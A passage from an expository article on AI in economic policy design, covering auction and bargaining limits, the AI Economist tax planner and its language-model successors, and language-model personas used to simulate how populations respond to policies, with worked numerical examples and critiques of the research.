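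Endorsement is an imperfect measure of agreement. People who want a much higher minimum wage and people who want none might all endorse a statement that workers deserve fair pay and small firms need to survive, while still disagreeing about what the minimum wage should be. The change in members' views is better evidence of agreement, but a group can also converge on a mistake.

*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, accepts the study's statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships that are part of democracy. People who work out a compromise face to face may come to trust each other, and a well-written statement can't replace that trust. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that despite many demonstrations, researchers have done relatively little to measure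 how well language models help people deliberate.

### Simulated bidders and borrowed objectives

Of these applications, auctions come closest to the conditions AlphaFold had, because a developer can simulate as many bidders as needed and calculate revenue exactly and immediately. Incentive compatibility also helps with the problem of people reacting to the tool, since bidders gain nothing by lying even when they know the rules. But it protects only against bidders who lie on their own, so a group that colludes can still cheat the seller.

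The simulated bidders also have to resemble real ones. If real values in the two-bidder example ranged only from 0 to 0.4, the seller with a reserve price of 1/2 would never sell anything. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) finds that reinforcement learning's successes depend on accurate simulators. Koster's virtual players were accurate because they learned from many people playing almost the same game, but there are no records of thousands of similar fisheries treaties to learn from.

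Outside auctions, the objective is also a substitute for what people want. Votes measure which rule players liked after ten rounds, and ratings measure whether people liked a statement. Both are easy to collect, but neither shows whether the parties will still think an agreement is fair in ten years.

### States that can refuse

An auctioneer owns the item for sale, and the planner in Koster's second game controls the pool. Nobody has that kind of control over states, which can refuse to join an agreement or leave it later. This makes some good outcomes impossible under any set of rules.

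Suppose a state could close a polluting power station near its border. Only that state knows what closure would cost it, and only its neighbour knows how much it would benefit. Each figure is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, the neighbour could pay for the closure and both would gain. But Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no incentive-compatible rule can secure every such deal if both sides may refuse and no outsider contributes money.

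The best possible rule in this example closes the power station only when the benefit exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. It misses about 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable ones, so the two states lose only about 16% of the possible gains. An AI system can't find a better rule, because the theorem covers every rule. An outside body could help by subsidising the deal.

AI can still show where a simple rule will fail. Under one such rule, a coin toss decides which side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. This rule secures 75% of the possible gains in the power station example, but it can do much worse when costs and benefits follow other patterns. *A New Lower Bound for the Random Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) looked for the worst case using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites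 programs. The search found a case where the rule secures only about 48% of the possible gains, slightly worse than any example people had found. Negotiators could use the same kind of search to look for weaknesses in a draft treaty.

The right to refuse also makes majority votes a poor objective. In Koster's most unequal games, the richest player had 10 of the group's 16 coins but only one of its four votes. The rule trained on self-interested virtual players favoured the three poorer players, and the richest soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. This happened even though the richest player couldn't leave the game. A state with most of the fishing boats could leave a treaty, which would then no longer cover those boats.

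A developer could instead train a system to maximise the smallest gain any essential party gets over having no agreement. To calculate that gain, the system would need to know how well each state would do on its own. This is also private information, and every state would have a reason to exaggerate it to get better terms.

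## AI-designed tax policy

To know whether a new income tax schedule is better than the old one, a government has to predict its effects on how much people work, what they buy from each other and when they choose to earn income. Auction designers often don't need to predict how bidders will behave, because they can make honesty the best strategy. Governments can rarely test a new tax schedule by experiment, so researchers have built artificial economies in which one AI system sets the taxes and others respond to them.

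The best-known of these is the AI Economist, built by researchers at Harvard and the software company Salesforce. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) applies it to an old problem in taxation. Taxing high earners and sharing out the money makes incomes more equal, but it also gives people less reason to work. Ideally, a government would tax people's ability to earn, but it can see only what they do earn.

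### Gathering, trading and building

Four simulated workers live on a 25-by-25 grid, or ten on a 40-by-40 grid. They collect wood and stone, which reappear at random on certain squares. Building a house from one unit of each earns a worker between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the worker's building skill. Workers can also sell wood and stone to each other for up to 10 coins a unit. Moving one square or collecting something takes 0.21 units of effort, making a market offer takes 0.05, and building a house takes 2.1.

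A game lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of each year, a social planner sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets. Each rate applies only to the part of a worker's income inside its bracket. Rates run from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, so there are 21⁷, or about 1.8 billion, possible schedules. At the end of the year, the program collects the tax and divides it equally among the workers. The planner can see market prices and what each worker owns and has earned, but not how skilled the worker is.

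Each worker learns to maximise its utility:

u = (C^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

Here *C* is the worker's coins after tax, *L* is the worker's total effort so far, and η is 0.23, which makes each extra coin worth less as the worker gets richer. One more coin adds about 0.59 utility for a worker with 10 coins and about 0.20 for a worker with 1,000.

This is why taxes discourage work. The least skilled builder earns 10 coins a house. If it already has the materials and can't sell them, then without tax, another house is worth the effort until it has about 880 coins. If tax takes half of each payment, it stops building at about 43 coins, not counting its share of the redistributed money.

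The workers specialised without being programmed to. Those with little building skill gathered and sold materials, while the most skilled bought materials and built houses. Total production also fell as taxes rose. Zheng and colleagues take both results as signs that the simulation captures some features of a real economy.

### Two objectives for the planner

The researchers trained planners on two different objectives. The first multiplies equality by productivity:

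(1 − N/(N − 1) × Gini) × total coins

*N* is the number of workers, and the first bracket measures equality, from 0 when one worker has everything to 1 when all have the same amount. Suppose four workers end with 10, 20, 30 and 140 coins. The total is 200, equality is one third, and the score is about 67. If a tax left them with 30, 35, 40 and 75 instead, the total would fall to 180, but equality would rise to 0.74 and the score would double to 133.

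Multiplying out the formula for four workers gives a simpler version of the same score:

2 × poorest + 4/3 × second poorest + 2/3 × second richest + 0 × richest

The richest worker's coins therefore add nothing to the score unless they are taxed. Effort isn't counted either, so a tax schedule that made everyone work to exhaustion could score well.

Zheng and colleagues call the second objective utilitarian. It is a weighted average of the workers' utilities, so it does include effort:

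Σ ωᵢuᵢ, with each weight ωᵢ proportional to 1/Cᵢ

A worker with 100 coins counts ten times as much as one with 1,000. Utilitarians more commonly give everyone the same weight.

### Training the workers and the planner together

Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning control the planner and the workers. The workers share one network but behave differently because the network receives each worker's own skill, position and possessions as input.

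Training the planner and the workers at the same time is unstable. When the planner changes the tax rates, the workers' strategies may stop working, and when the workers change strategies, what the planner has learned about which rates work becomes outdated. The problem is worse early in training, when both act largely at random. Workers acting at random spend a lot of effort for little income and may learn to do nothing. They may also learn to do nothing if the planner, trying random rates, taxes away nearly everything they earn.

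Zheng and colleagues therefore trained them in stages. The workers first spent tens of millions of steps in an economy without taxes, while the program gradually introduced a penalty for effort. Taxes began in the second stage, which lasted a billion steps. The maximum rate started at 10% and rose to 100% over 27 million steps. Early in this stage, the program also kept the planner's choices close to random, so that the workers learned to respond to many tax schedules before the planner began to optimise. Both sides then adapted to each other until the stage ended.

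Nobody has proved that this procedure finds the best tax. Rawat points out that in most work of this kind, researchers say training has converged when the behaviour stops changing, which doesn't guarantee that the economy has reached an equilibrium.

### The Saez formula

The AI planner's main rival was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best marginal rate at an income *z*:

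τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + α(z)e(z))

*G*(*z*) is how much society values an extra pound for people who earn more than *z*, relative to an extra pound for the average person. α(*z*) describes how incomes are spread at and above *z*. The elasticity *e*(*z*) is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep of each extra pound they earn rises by 1%.

For the top bracket, if society places no value on extra money for the people in it, the formula becomes

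τ = 1 / (1 + ae)

where *a* is the average income of people in the bracket divided by the amount by which that average exceeds the bracket's threshold. Suppose the top rate applies above £100,000 and the people who pay it earn £300,000 on average. Then *a* is 300/200, or 1.5. With an elasticity of 0.87, the best top rate is 43%.

To see why, suppose the government raises the rate from 43% to 44%. If nobody reacted, the average top earner would pay £2,000 more. But top earners now keep 56p of each extra pound instead of 57p, which is 1.75% less, so their incomes fall by about 1.5%, or £4,600. The government loses 43% of that, which is also about £2,000. The gain and the loss cancel out, so no other rate would raise more money. If the elasticity were 3, the loss would be nearly £6,800 and the government would raise more by cutting the rate. The formula then gives a best rate of 18%.

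The incomes here are invented and the two rates are illustrative, but both elasticities come from the AI Economist. Zheng and colleagues first estimated the elasticity by comparing total income under different flat taxes, much as economists do with real data, and got about 0.87. They then tried a range of values in the Saez formula and found that welfare was highest at about 3.

Much of the difference arises because the formula assumes that each person's reaction to a tax affects only their own income. In the simulation, only the best builder earned enough to pay the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins. When that rate rose, the builder bought less wood and stone, prices and sales fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less too. Setting the elasticity to 3 partly makes up for this omission by lowering the recommended taxes. That value is a correction factor, and the researchers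 could find it only by rerunning the whole simulated economy for each value they tried, which a real government can't do.

### How the AI planner did

The researchers began with an economy simple enough for the Saez formula to be right. Its 100 workers chose only how much to work, and couldn't trade or otherwise affect each other. The paper's utility function implies that every worker's income had the same elasticity, 0.4. The AI planner reached almost the same tax rates and welfare as the formula. This was a useful check on the training method, but the formula already solves this problem without AI.

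In the economy with gathering, trading and building, the AI planner did better than the Saez tax:

| Objective | Gain with four workers | Gain with ten workers |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | over 8% | 2% |
| Equality × productivity | over 12% | 8.6% |

The AI-designed policy also beat an economy without taxes and a version of the 2018 US federal rates. The results were similar on four other maps with ten workers, although on one map its lead over the US rates on equality times productivity could have been due to chance.

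In one respect the comparison was generous to the Saez tax, because the researchers gave it the elasticity that worked best for each map and objective. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) had instead estimated the elasticity from data in an earlier paper, also called *The AI Economist*, and reported a larger gain of 16% on equality times productivity. (The two simulations also differ in other ways.)

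The comparison with Saez's formula was unfair because the formula is designed to maximise a weighted sum of utilities, not equality times productivity. Even the ordinary US rates often beat it on the second measure. Some of the 12% gain may therefore come from training the AI planner on the same measure the researchers used to judge it. The utilitarian comparison is closer to a fair test, and there the gain shrank from 8% to 2% when the number of workers rose from four to ten. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, but the drop is a concern because a real economy has millions of workers.

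### A strange schedule, and how workers exploited it

Most income taxes charge higher marginal rates on higher incomes, but in the four-worker economy, the AI planner set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on incomes from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. Under this schedule, the most skilled worker transferred 46% more to the others than under the rival taxes, and the less skilled workers earned 9% more from trading.

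Zheng and colleagues say that the economy is too complex for an intuitive explanation of these rates. The best schedule also changed with the number of workers, the objective, and which workers started on the half of the map that had wood. They regard this as evidence that the method adapts well, but a minister might worry that the planner had fitted its rates to arbitrary features of the map. With only four workers, whose skills never change, a bracket may contain just one or two of them, so a schedule that formally applies to everyone could work rather like a personal tax on each.

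The trained workers discovered for themselves that they could pay less tax under the schedule by alternating between years of high and low income. Suppose, to use simpler rates, that income is tax-free up to 40 coins, taxed at 60% from 40 to 160, and taxed at 10% above that. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 72 each year, or 144 in all. A worker who earns nothing in the first year and 320 in the second pays only 88. The workers didn't alternate under the US rates, which rise steadily with income, so alternating doesn't lower the total tax.

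The AI planner still performed better because it had trained against workers who were learning to avoid its taxes. This gives it an advantage over systems that learn only from old records, such as the fisheries model that captains could fool by changing their behaviour.

### Tests on people

For the 2020 paper, the team also tested an AI-designed tax with human players. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and put them in groups of four. Each group played five-minute games under four tax systems in random order. Players received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 based on their utility in the game.

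The AI tax here was a fixed schedule the researchers picked from several that had done well in simulation. They didn't retrain it, but they divided all its income thresholds by three because people earned less than the neural networks had.

In 51 games with 58 players, the AI tax and the Saez tax scored about the same when measured by equality times productivity, and the AI tax had a statistically clear advantage only over having no taxes. In a second batch of 60 games with 51 players, Zheng and colleagues compared the taxes using a welfare measure that gives more weight to poorer players, and the AI tax clearly beat all three alternatives.

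These results are encouraging for a tax designed entirely in simulation, but the people played a simpler game than the simulated workers did. The researchers removed trade because they couldn't design a trading screen that players found usable, and they made walking and collecting free. In the simulations, part of the AI tax's advantage came from trade. Under the Saez tax, the best builder collected more of its own materials and bought less from poorer workers. The human games had no trade, so the AI tax's success there must have had other causes.

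Unlike the networks, some people also blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners, perhaps because without trade they had less to gain from leaving others alone.

### Language models as taxpayers

The AI Economist's networks were trained from scratch over a billion steps. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with a general language model and a scaffold. A single small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, played both the planner and the 100 workers. Each worker had a short biography and an earning power drawn from a distribution that matches US census data. One was a 32-year-old entrepreneur who felt that higher taxes punished success.

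Workers chose how many hours a week to work, from 0 to 100. Once a tax year, the planner could change the rate in each bracket by up to 20 percentage points. The program put earlier choices and their results into the prompt, and told the model either to try something new or to stay close to the best choice so far. Neither side's network changed during the simulation. Without the instruction to stay close to the best choice, the planner's score fell from 85% of the best achievable welfare to 63%.

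The planner also did better when workers had more time to adjust. When a tax year lasted only eight steps, it reached 62% of the optimum, because workers were still reacting to one tax schedule when the next took effect. With 128 steps it reached 90%. Replacing Llama with GPT-4o, a much stronger general model, raised this to 98%.

Karten and colleagues are inconsistent about how their planner compares with the Saez tax. They write in the abstract that it improves welfare relative to Saez, and in the introduction that it reaches similar welfare, but in their results it did worse. In the version with seven tax brackets, the language model's schedule raised welfare by 93% over the US rates, while the Saez schedule raised it by 114%. The Saez schedule also raised welfare more in a simpler version with three brackets.

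However, the researchers made the Saez schedules by searching for improvements near the language model's schedule, because they had no other good starting point. This conventional method improved on the model's schedule by about a tenth. The model did respectably for a small one without special training, but it didn't outperform economic theory.

The 93% gain over the US rates is also less impressive than it seems. In the seven-bracket version, a worker loses a fixed amount of utility whenever the model playing that worker outputs that the worker is dissatisfied with the taxes. The penalty is large enough that one badly chosen bracket could halve a worker's utility. Much of the gain may therefore come from satisfying the tax opinions that a language model wrote for the characters in the biographies.

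*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang et al., 2025) also used language models for both the households and the tax planner, in an economy with wages, prices, savings and interest rates. Fifty households decided each month how willing they were to work and how much to spend, and reviewed their past decisions every quarter. For the first 40 months of a 120-month simulation, the AI planner scored no higher on equality times productivity than the US rates or the Saez tax. It then moved ahead of both and mostly stayed ahead, as did two other language models used as the planner.

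The Saez tax in this comparison may not have been a fair baseline. Wang and colleagues print a general formula that differs from the one above and gives rates that fall towards zero for the highest incomes, but their top-rate formula is the usual 1/(1 + *ae*), which doesn't fall to zero. If they used the general formula as printed, that would explain why their Saez tax charged the poor higher rates than the rich, which they say is why it did badly.

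The two simulations also give opposite results on the more basic question of whether taxes lower output. In the AI Economist, the economy without taxes always produced the most. In TaxAgent it produced the least, and its unemployment was above 10%, compared with 2 to 5% under the three tax systems. An adviser using the first simulation would warn that redistribution lowers output, while one using the second would recommend it as a way to raise output, and neither simulation can show which adviser is right.

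### Larger economies and real data

*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), by Trott, Zheng and others, extends the AI Economist to the COVID-19 pandemic in an attempt to make the simulated economy more realistic. It uses real data to simulate infections, vaccinations and unemployment in the United States, and trains planners to set state and federal policy. The paper presents this as a proof of concept.

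TaxAI, a later simulator, is closer to the models economists use. As *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) describes it, households pay taxes on income, wealth and spending, and the government also learns how much to spend. The paper adds a universal basic income, which the planner sets together with the taxes. According to Rawat, TaxAI's makers calibrated it to American data and ran it with up to 10,000 households.

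A simulated economy calibrated to match today's incomes can still react to new taxes in ways that the real one never would. Rawat reports that one AI planner trained in TaxAI achieved four times the output per person of the Saez tax and nineteen times that of the 2022 US federal rates. No change in income tax could plausibly multiply American output by nineteen.

Testing a learned policy in economic models that other people built would be a useful safeguard. Rawat describes how Hinterlang and Taenzer trained an AI system to set interest rates, then tested its rules in eleven independent economic models. Inflation and output varied less under the AI's rules than under standard ones. This makes it less likely that the rules exploit a quirk of one simulator, though it doesn't prove they would work in reality. None of the tax planners described here has passed a comparable test. Much of the research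 still uses the original toy economy, and *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) tests a new planning method on the same four workers and 25-by-25 grid.

The successor most relevant to agreements between states is RICE-N, a simulation of climate negotiations. Each region of the world is a learner that decides how much to save, how far to cut emissions, what to import and what tariffs to charge. The regions negotiate every five simulated years. Under one set of rules, pairs of regions exchange promises to cut emissions. Under another, a region proposes a climate club whose members all accept a minimum cut, and the members charge each outsider a tariff that rises with the gap between the club's minimum and the outsider's own cut.

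In the cases tested, the club held together without a central authority, and both sets of rules slowed warming but reduced production slightly. Unlike taxpayers in the AI Economist, regions can refuse to join. The researchers warn that the tariff could act as a carbon tax on poorer regions unless richer ones share money or technology.

### Does simulation escape the Lucas critique?

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data are an unreliable guide to new policies, because people formed their habits under the old ones. Suppose twenty years of records show that surgeons work the same hours whether the top tax rate is 40% or 45%. A government that relies on these records to raise the rate to 80% might find that many surgeons retire early.

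Zheng and colleagues claim that the AI Economist "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because its simulated workers adapt to each new policy. The claim is partly justified, since the workers do learn new behaviour when taxes change. For example, they learned to alternate between years of high and low income without being programmed to, which a statistical model of incomes under the old taxes would not have predicted.

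The simulated workers can choose only among 50 actions written by the designers, which let them move, gather, trade, build or wait. They can't hide income, learn a new skill, set up a company, emigrate or vote against the planner. Real taxpayers do all of these things, and a high tax gives them more reason to.

Leaving an option out of a simulation can reverse its result. Suppose a tax schedule takes 200 coins a year from the best builder, who would emigrate to avoid paying more than 150. In a simulation without emigration, the builder stays and the schedule may look like the best one available. If emigration were possible, the builder would leave, and the other workers would lose both the tax revenue and their best customer. More training wouldn't reveal the problem, because the workers can't learn to do something the program doesn't allow.

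The designers also set the workers' preferences. η and how much workers dislike effort stay the same under every tax, and together they largely determine how strongly workers react to it. If real people dislike work more than the simulation assumes, it will underestimate their response to every new schedule. The 2021 paper also considers only rational behaviour, whereas people in the earlier experiment sometimes trapped each other in corners.

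Karten and colleagues offer a different answer to Lucas. In one version of their simulation, workers can vote each year to replace the planner, so the policy changes along with the economy. This may help a government correct its mistakes sooner, but it doesn't help anyone predict how people will react to a tax they have never faced, which Lucas thought past data couldn't show.

A designer could reduce the problem by adding more options, such as emigration, but each one needs a realistic cost. Evidence for that cost usually comes from how people behaved under past policies, so the critique still applies, though to a smaller part of the model.

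### Who chooses the welfare function?

A planner can optimise any objective that a computer can calculate, which Zheng and colleagues count as a strength, but somebody has to choose the objective. Suppose one tax leaves four people with 40, 40, 40 and 200 coins, and another leaves them with 50, 50, 50 and 90. The first is better if all coins count equally, since the total is 320 instead of 240, but the second is better if only the poorest person matters. The second also scores higher on equality times productivity, by 200 to 160. Better AI can't settle which tax is best, because the disagreement is about what to value.

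An objective can also have consequences that its name doesn't suggest. Equality times productivity, for example, gives no value to the richest person's income. The "utilitarian" objective can even fall when somebody gains and nobody loses. Ignoring effort, two workers with 100 and 1,000 coins have a weighted average utility of 63.7. If the richer worker receives another 1,000 coins at nobody's expense, the average falls to 63.1, because that worker's high utility now has less weight. A planner trained on this objective might therefore destroy wealth.

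Researchers usually chose the objective in the simulations described here, but Wang and colleagues left it to the language model, asking for the tax rates it would "consider best for society". The model raised taxes on higher incomes, and its choices mostly favoured equality. Its training presumably shaped those choices, but no official or voter could have read the objective in advance, and another model might have used a different one.

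Voting, as in Koster's experiments with a common fund, is more democratic but has its own problems. In a three-worker version of Karten's simulation, two workers kept electing each other as planner, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose or fell depending on who won.

The planners in the pandemic simulation optimize for both public health and economic output, so somebody has to decide how much output a government should give up to prevent a death. Politicians make such decisions all the time but rarely put a number on them. An AI planner needs a number, which would at least let the public see it and object. But Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately build a future system to increase inequality and present the result as the computer's finding. They recommend that anyone who bases policy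 on such a simulation publish the code.

Agreement between countries would be even harder. If an international planner weighted people by the inverse of their income, someone earning $1,000 a year would count fifty times as much as someone earning $50,000. Many philosophers might approve, but rich countries would probably refuse to take part.

### Use by governments

None of the papers on these systems reports that a government has used one to set a tax. Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they didn't endorse their own tax schedule for the real economy, and in 2021 that their results were "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". Rawat's 2026 survey describes practical uses of reinforcement learning in recommendations, online markets, business operations and physical systems, but treats tax planning only as research. Rawat calls the AI Economist's result "suggestive rather than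 decisive", partly because it depends on the choice of welfare function and which reactions the designers included.

A finance ministry could still use the simulated taxpayers without the planner. Officials would write a tax schedule themselves and let the trained simulated workers look for ways to pay less. If the workers found that alternating between high and low incomes saved money, an accountant could quickly confirm it from the tax rules, even if the simulated economy were otherwise unrealistic. The search would miss any loophole that required an action the simulation didn't include, so failing to find one wouldn't prove that the schedule was safe.

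## Simulated populations for testing policy

A government that wants to know how its own citizens would react to a policy needs simulated people who resemble them, whereas the workers in the AI Economist didn't represent anyone in particular. For example, a ministry considering a £2,000 grant for home insulation might want to know how many more households would insulate.

To test an insulation grant, a ministry would start with a simulated population, such as 10,000 households with the same mix of ages, incomes, homes and regions as the census. A rule or model would determine what each household does. An environment would add up their choices and feed the results back to them. If thousands of households ordered insulation at once, for example, installers would raise their prices and some households would drop out. The ministry would run the simulation with and without the grant, using the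 same households and random numbers both times, and the difference between the two runs would be the grant's estimated effect.

The simulated environment can affect results as much as the simulated people do. In *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026), language models played four buyers and four sellers in a small market. They captured 89% of the possible gains from trade when a central program matched sealed bids and offers, but 56% when it paired them at random to bargain. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, captured all the gains under the first rule and 35% in an auction where traders arrived one at a time. A ministry that simulated households perfectly could therefore still get the wrong answer if it misdescribed the market for insulation.

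### Three ways to model a choice

The simplest way to model a household's decisions is with a hand-written rule, such as "insulate if the savings repay the cost within five years". Anyone can read and criticise the rule, but it leaves out whatever its author didn't think of. A learned model either imitates what real households did, which requires records of people in similar situations, or finds its own behaviour by reinforcement learning, which requires an objective that resembles what people want.

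The newest approach is to give a general language model a persona, as the LLM Economist does with workers who have short biographies. The designer might describe a 58-year-old nurse who owns a terraced house, then ask the model what she would do under a new policy. This needs no further training and works for any policy the designer can put into words, but nobody can read off the rule the model is following.

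*Empowering Economic Simulation Through Situation-Aware LLM-Driven Generative System* (Chen and Chen, 2026) compared the three approaches on how closely swings in the simulated economy resembled real ones. Simple rules scored 52%, reinforcement learning 71%, and the paper's own language-model system 81.5%. The language-model system was also best at predicting when booms and recessions would begin. However, the study is small, and the model's training data may have included the dates of the recessions.

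Personas can also handle money strangely. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 language-model agents in a simulated district of Pokhara, Nepal, and gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 of them at random. Nearly two simulated weeks later, the recipients had spent only 3–4% of the money. Real households typically spend 20–50% of a windfall, though those estimates often cover longer periods. A ministry that tested a cash stimulus on these agents would conclude that it barely works. Switching to another language model changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured, so the ministry's conclusion could depend on which model it used.

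### How closely simulated people match real ones

The most thorough test of personas is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), since updated with a newer model. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. Participants also completed surveys, economic games and five experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 then tried to predict each person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, using different amounts of information about that person.

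| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Persona with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Persona with the interview | 69.4% |
| Persona with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same people, asked again two weeks later | 79.5% |

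The last row is a realistic ceiling, since people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. The best persona comes fairly close to it, but one built only from the kind of data a census provides, such as age, race and income, barely beats giving everyone the most common answer. The better personas need interviews, and participants received $60 each, or about $63,000 in total.

Extra information didn't improve predictions in the economic games, in which people made choices with real money. The personas predicted no better than assuming everybody would make the average choice, and they behaved more like the rational, self-interested agents of economic theory than people do. The game results matter more to the ministry than the survey results, because a grant works by changing what people do with money.

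Some researchers try to simulate groups instead of individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a model that predicts how a group's answers divide among the options. On unseen questions from familiar surveys, about 4.5% of the group would have to change their answers to match the prediction exactly. Using the national figures for every group gives 5.6%, so most of the model's accuracy comes from those figures.

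Predicting the results of experiments is closer to what a policy simulator must do. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate 70 American survey experiments with 105,165 participants. Its predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.85, where 1 is perfect, and equalled or beat those of human forecasters. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), the correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies that GPT-4 could not have read, but low for field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports a more encouraging result for field experiments. GPT-4 picked the right outcome for about 78% of 319 of them, but they were already published and the model may have read some of them.

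A high correlation also doesn't mean that the predicted effects are the right size. If three letters to homeowners raise insulation by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and a simulator predicts 5, 10 and 15, the correlation is perfect. The ministry could safely use this simulator to choose the best letter, but not to decide whether the letter is worth its cost. Park and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 across their five experiments, yet the typical predicted effect was 4.9 times too large with the richest personas and 8.2 times too large with demographics alone. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) likewise concludes that models can recover whether an effect exists and its direction, but not necessarily its size.

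Scaling predictions down helps if the exaggeration is consistent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, 2026) reanalysed the 70 experiments with a score on which 0 means no better than predicting no effect and 1 means perfect prediction. Scaling GPT-4's predictions by a factor learned from the other studies raised its score from 0.10 to 0.66. But the factor may not carry over to another model or subject. In a separate test, Shao and colleagues told people simulated by Claude Sonnet 5.5 how many Americans support action on climate change. The simulated people's beliefs about what others think moved by 0.065 standard deviations, compared with 0.351 for real people, so the model underestimated the effect more than fivefold.

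### Right averages, wrong effect

Suppose the ministry has two simulators and doesn't yet know that the grant would raise the share of households that insulate from 30% to 40%.

| | Without the grant | With the grant | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real households | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Simulator A | 33% | 37% | 4 points |
| Simulator B | 45% | 55% | 10 points |

Before the grant exists, the ministry can check only the first column. Simulator A is off by 3 points there and Simulator B by 15, so the ministry would choose A and underestimate the effect by more than half. This happens because A's errors have opposite signs and add up when one result is subtracted from the other, whereas B's are equal and cancel out.

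In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three language models to simulate 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in a real experiment with 11 ways of encouraging climate action. The models' errors in predicting individual answers were only 7% larger than those of ordinary regression models fitted to human data, but their errors in estimating the effects of these interventions were twice as large. Across countries, accuracy about answers had almost no relation to accuracy about effects (a correlation of 0.10).

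Li and Ji then chose a prompt the way a ministry would have to, by testing which one best matched people who had received no encouragement. That prompt made the estimated effects worse in eight of nine cases. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error about what people would do rose from 8 to 44 percentage points. A different prompt improved eight of the nine estimates, but the ministry would have had no reason to choose it. All three models were small and are now old, so current ones may do better. But a better model wouldn't make the ministry's check more informative.

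A small panel of personas can pass such a check without giving any useful estimate. Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, had 16 personas play a game in which two players can cooperate or betray each other. Average cooperation fell within the expected human range in three of four conditions and narrowly missed it in the fourth. Making the game much more likely to continue raised cooperation by about 8 percentage points, but the plausible range was −17 to +33 points. In a version without personas, changing the wording and position of one sentence raised cooperation from 0 of 40 choices to 37 of 40.

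### When the policy changes the person

In a real trial, a ministry offers the grant to some households at random, so the two groups contain the same mix of people. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that a language model doesn't preserve this mix. The model uses the whole prompt, including the policy, to fill in whatever the persona leaves out. If the prompt says that a homeowner has received a detailed letter about insulation grants, the model may simulate someone who was already interested in insulation.

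For each policy *a*, the average outcome depends on the outcome *Y* for each type of person *x* and on how common that type is:

Real trial: E[Y | a] = Σₓ E[Y | a, x] × P(x)

Language model: E[Y | a] = Σₓ E[Y | a, x] × P(x | a)

The only difference is that the mix of people depends on the policy in the second line. Suppose 60% of keen homeowners and 10% of the others insulate with or without a grant, so the grant has no effect. Without the grant in the prompt, the model generates a keen homeowner 40% of the time, so 30% of the simulated households insulate. With the grant in the prompt, it generates one 60% of the time, so 40% insulate. The simulation therefore overstates the grant's effect by 10 percentage points.

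Lin and colleagues suggest asking the simulated people about something the policy can't affect, such as their race. If the answers differ between the two runs, the simulated people have changed. The researchers found this drift in several major model families. Adding relevant details to the persona, such as how much the homeowner already cares about heating bills, can substantially reduce the bias. Less relevant details help inconsistently and sometimes make it worse. Hiding the experiment from the model isn't a complete solution either. According to *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), the model may then miss what real people would react to.

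### Using real people to correct the simulation

Most researchers validate simulated people by showing that they match real ones in a few studies, then trust them in others. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) considers this reasonable for exploring ideas but not for establishing an effect. The model may have been trained on the studies used to test it, and in a review of 53 papers, only one had compared models with people on new scenarios. Even mostly accurate answers can mislead if the errors are related to whatever the researcher is studying. In one demonstration, labels that were right 90% of the time produced an estimate off by about 30%.

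Hullman and colleagues prefer to combine a large simulation with a smaller human trial. Suppose the ministry simulates 10,000 households and gets an effect of 16 points. It also offers the real grant to half of 1,000 households and finds an effect of 9 points, but simulating those same households gives 15. The simulator was 6 points too high for the trial households, so the corrected estimate is 16 − 6 = 10 points. This estimate is more precise than the trial alone if the simulator's errors are fairly regular, but the simulation adds little if they are erratic. The method can make trials cheaper, but the ministry still has to try the policy on some real people.

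### The Economic World Model

Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, propose a common framework for simulating whole economies and invite economists and AI researchers to improve it together. The objective is to make simulated economic histories resemble real ones:

minimise D(p_sim, p_real) over φ and θ

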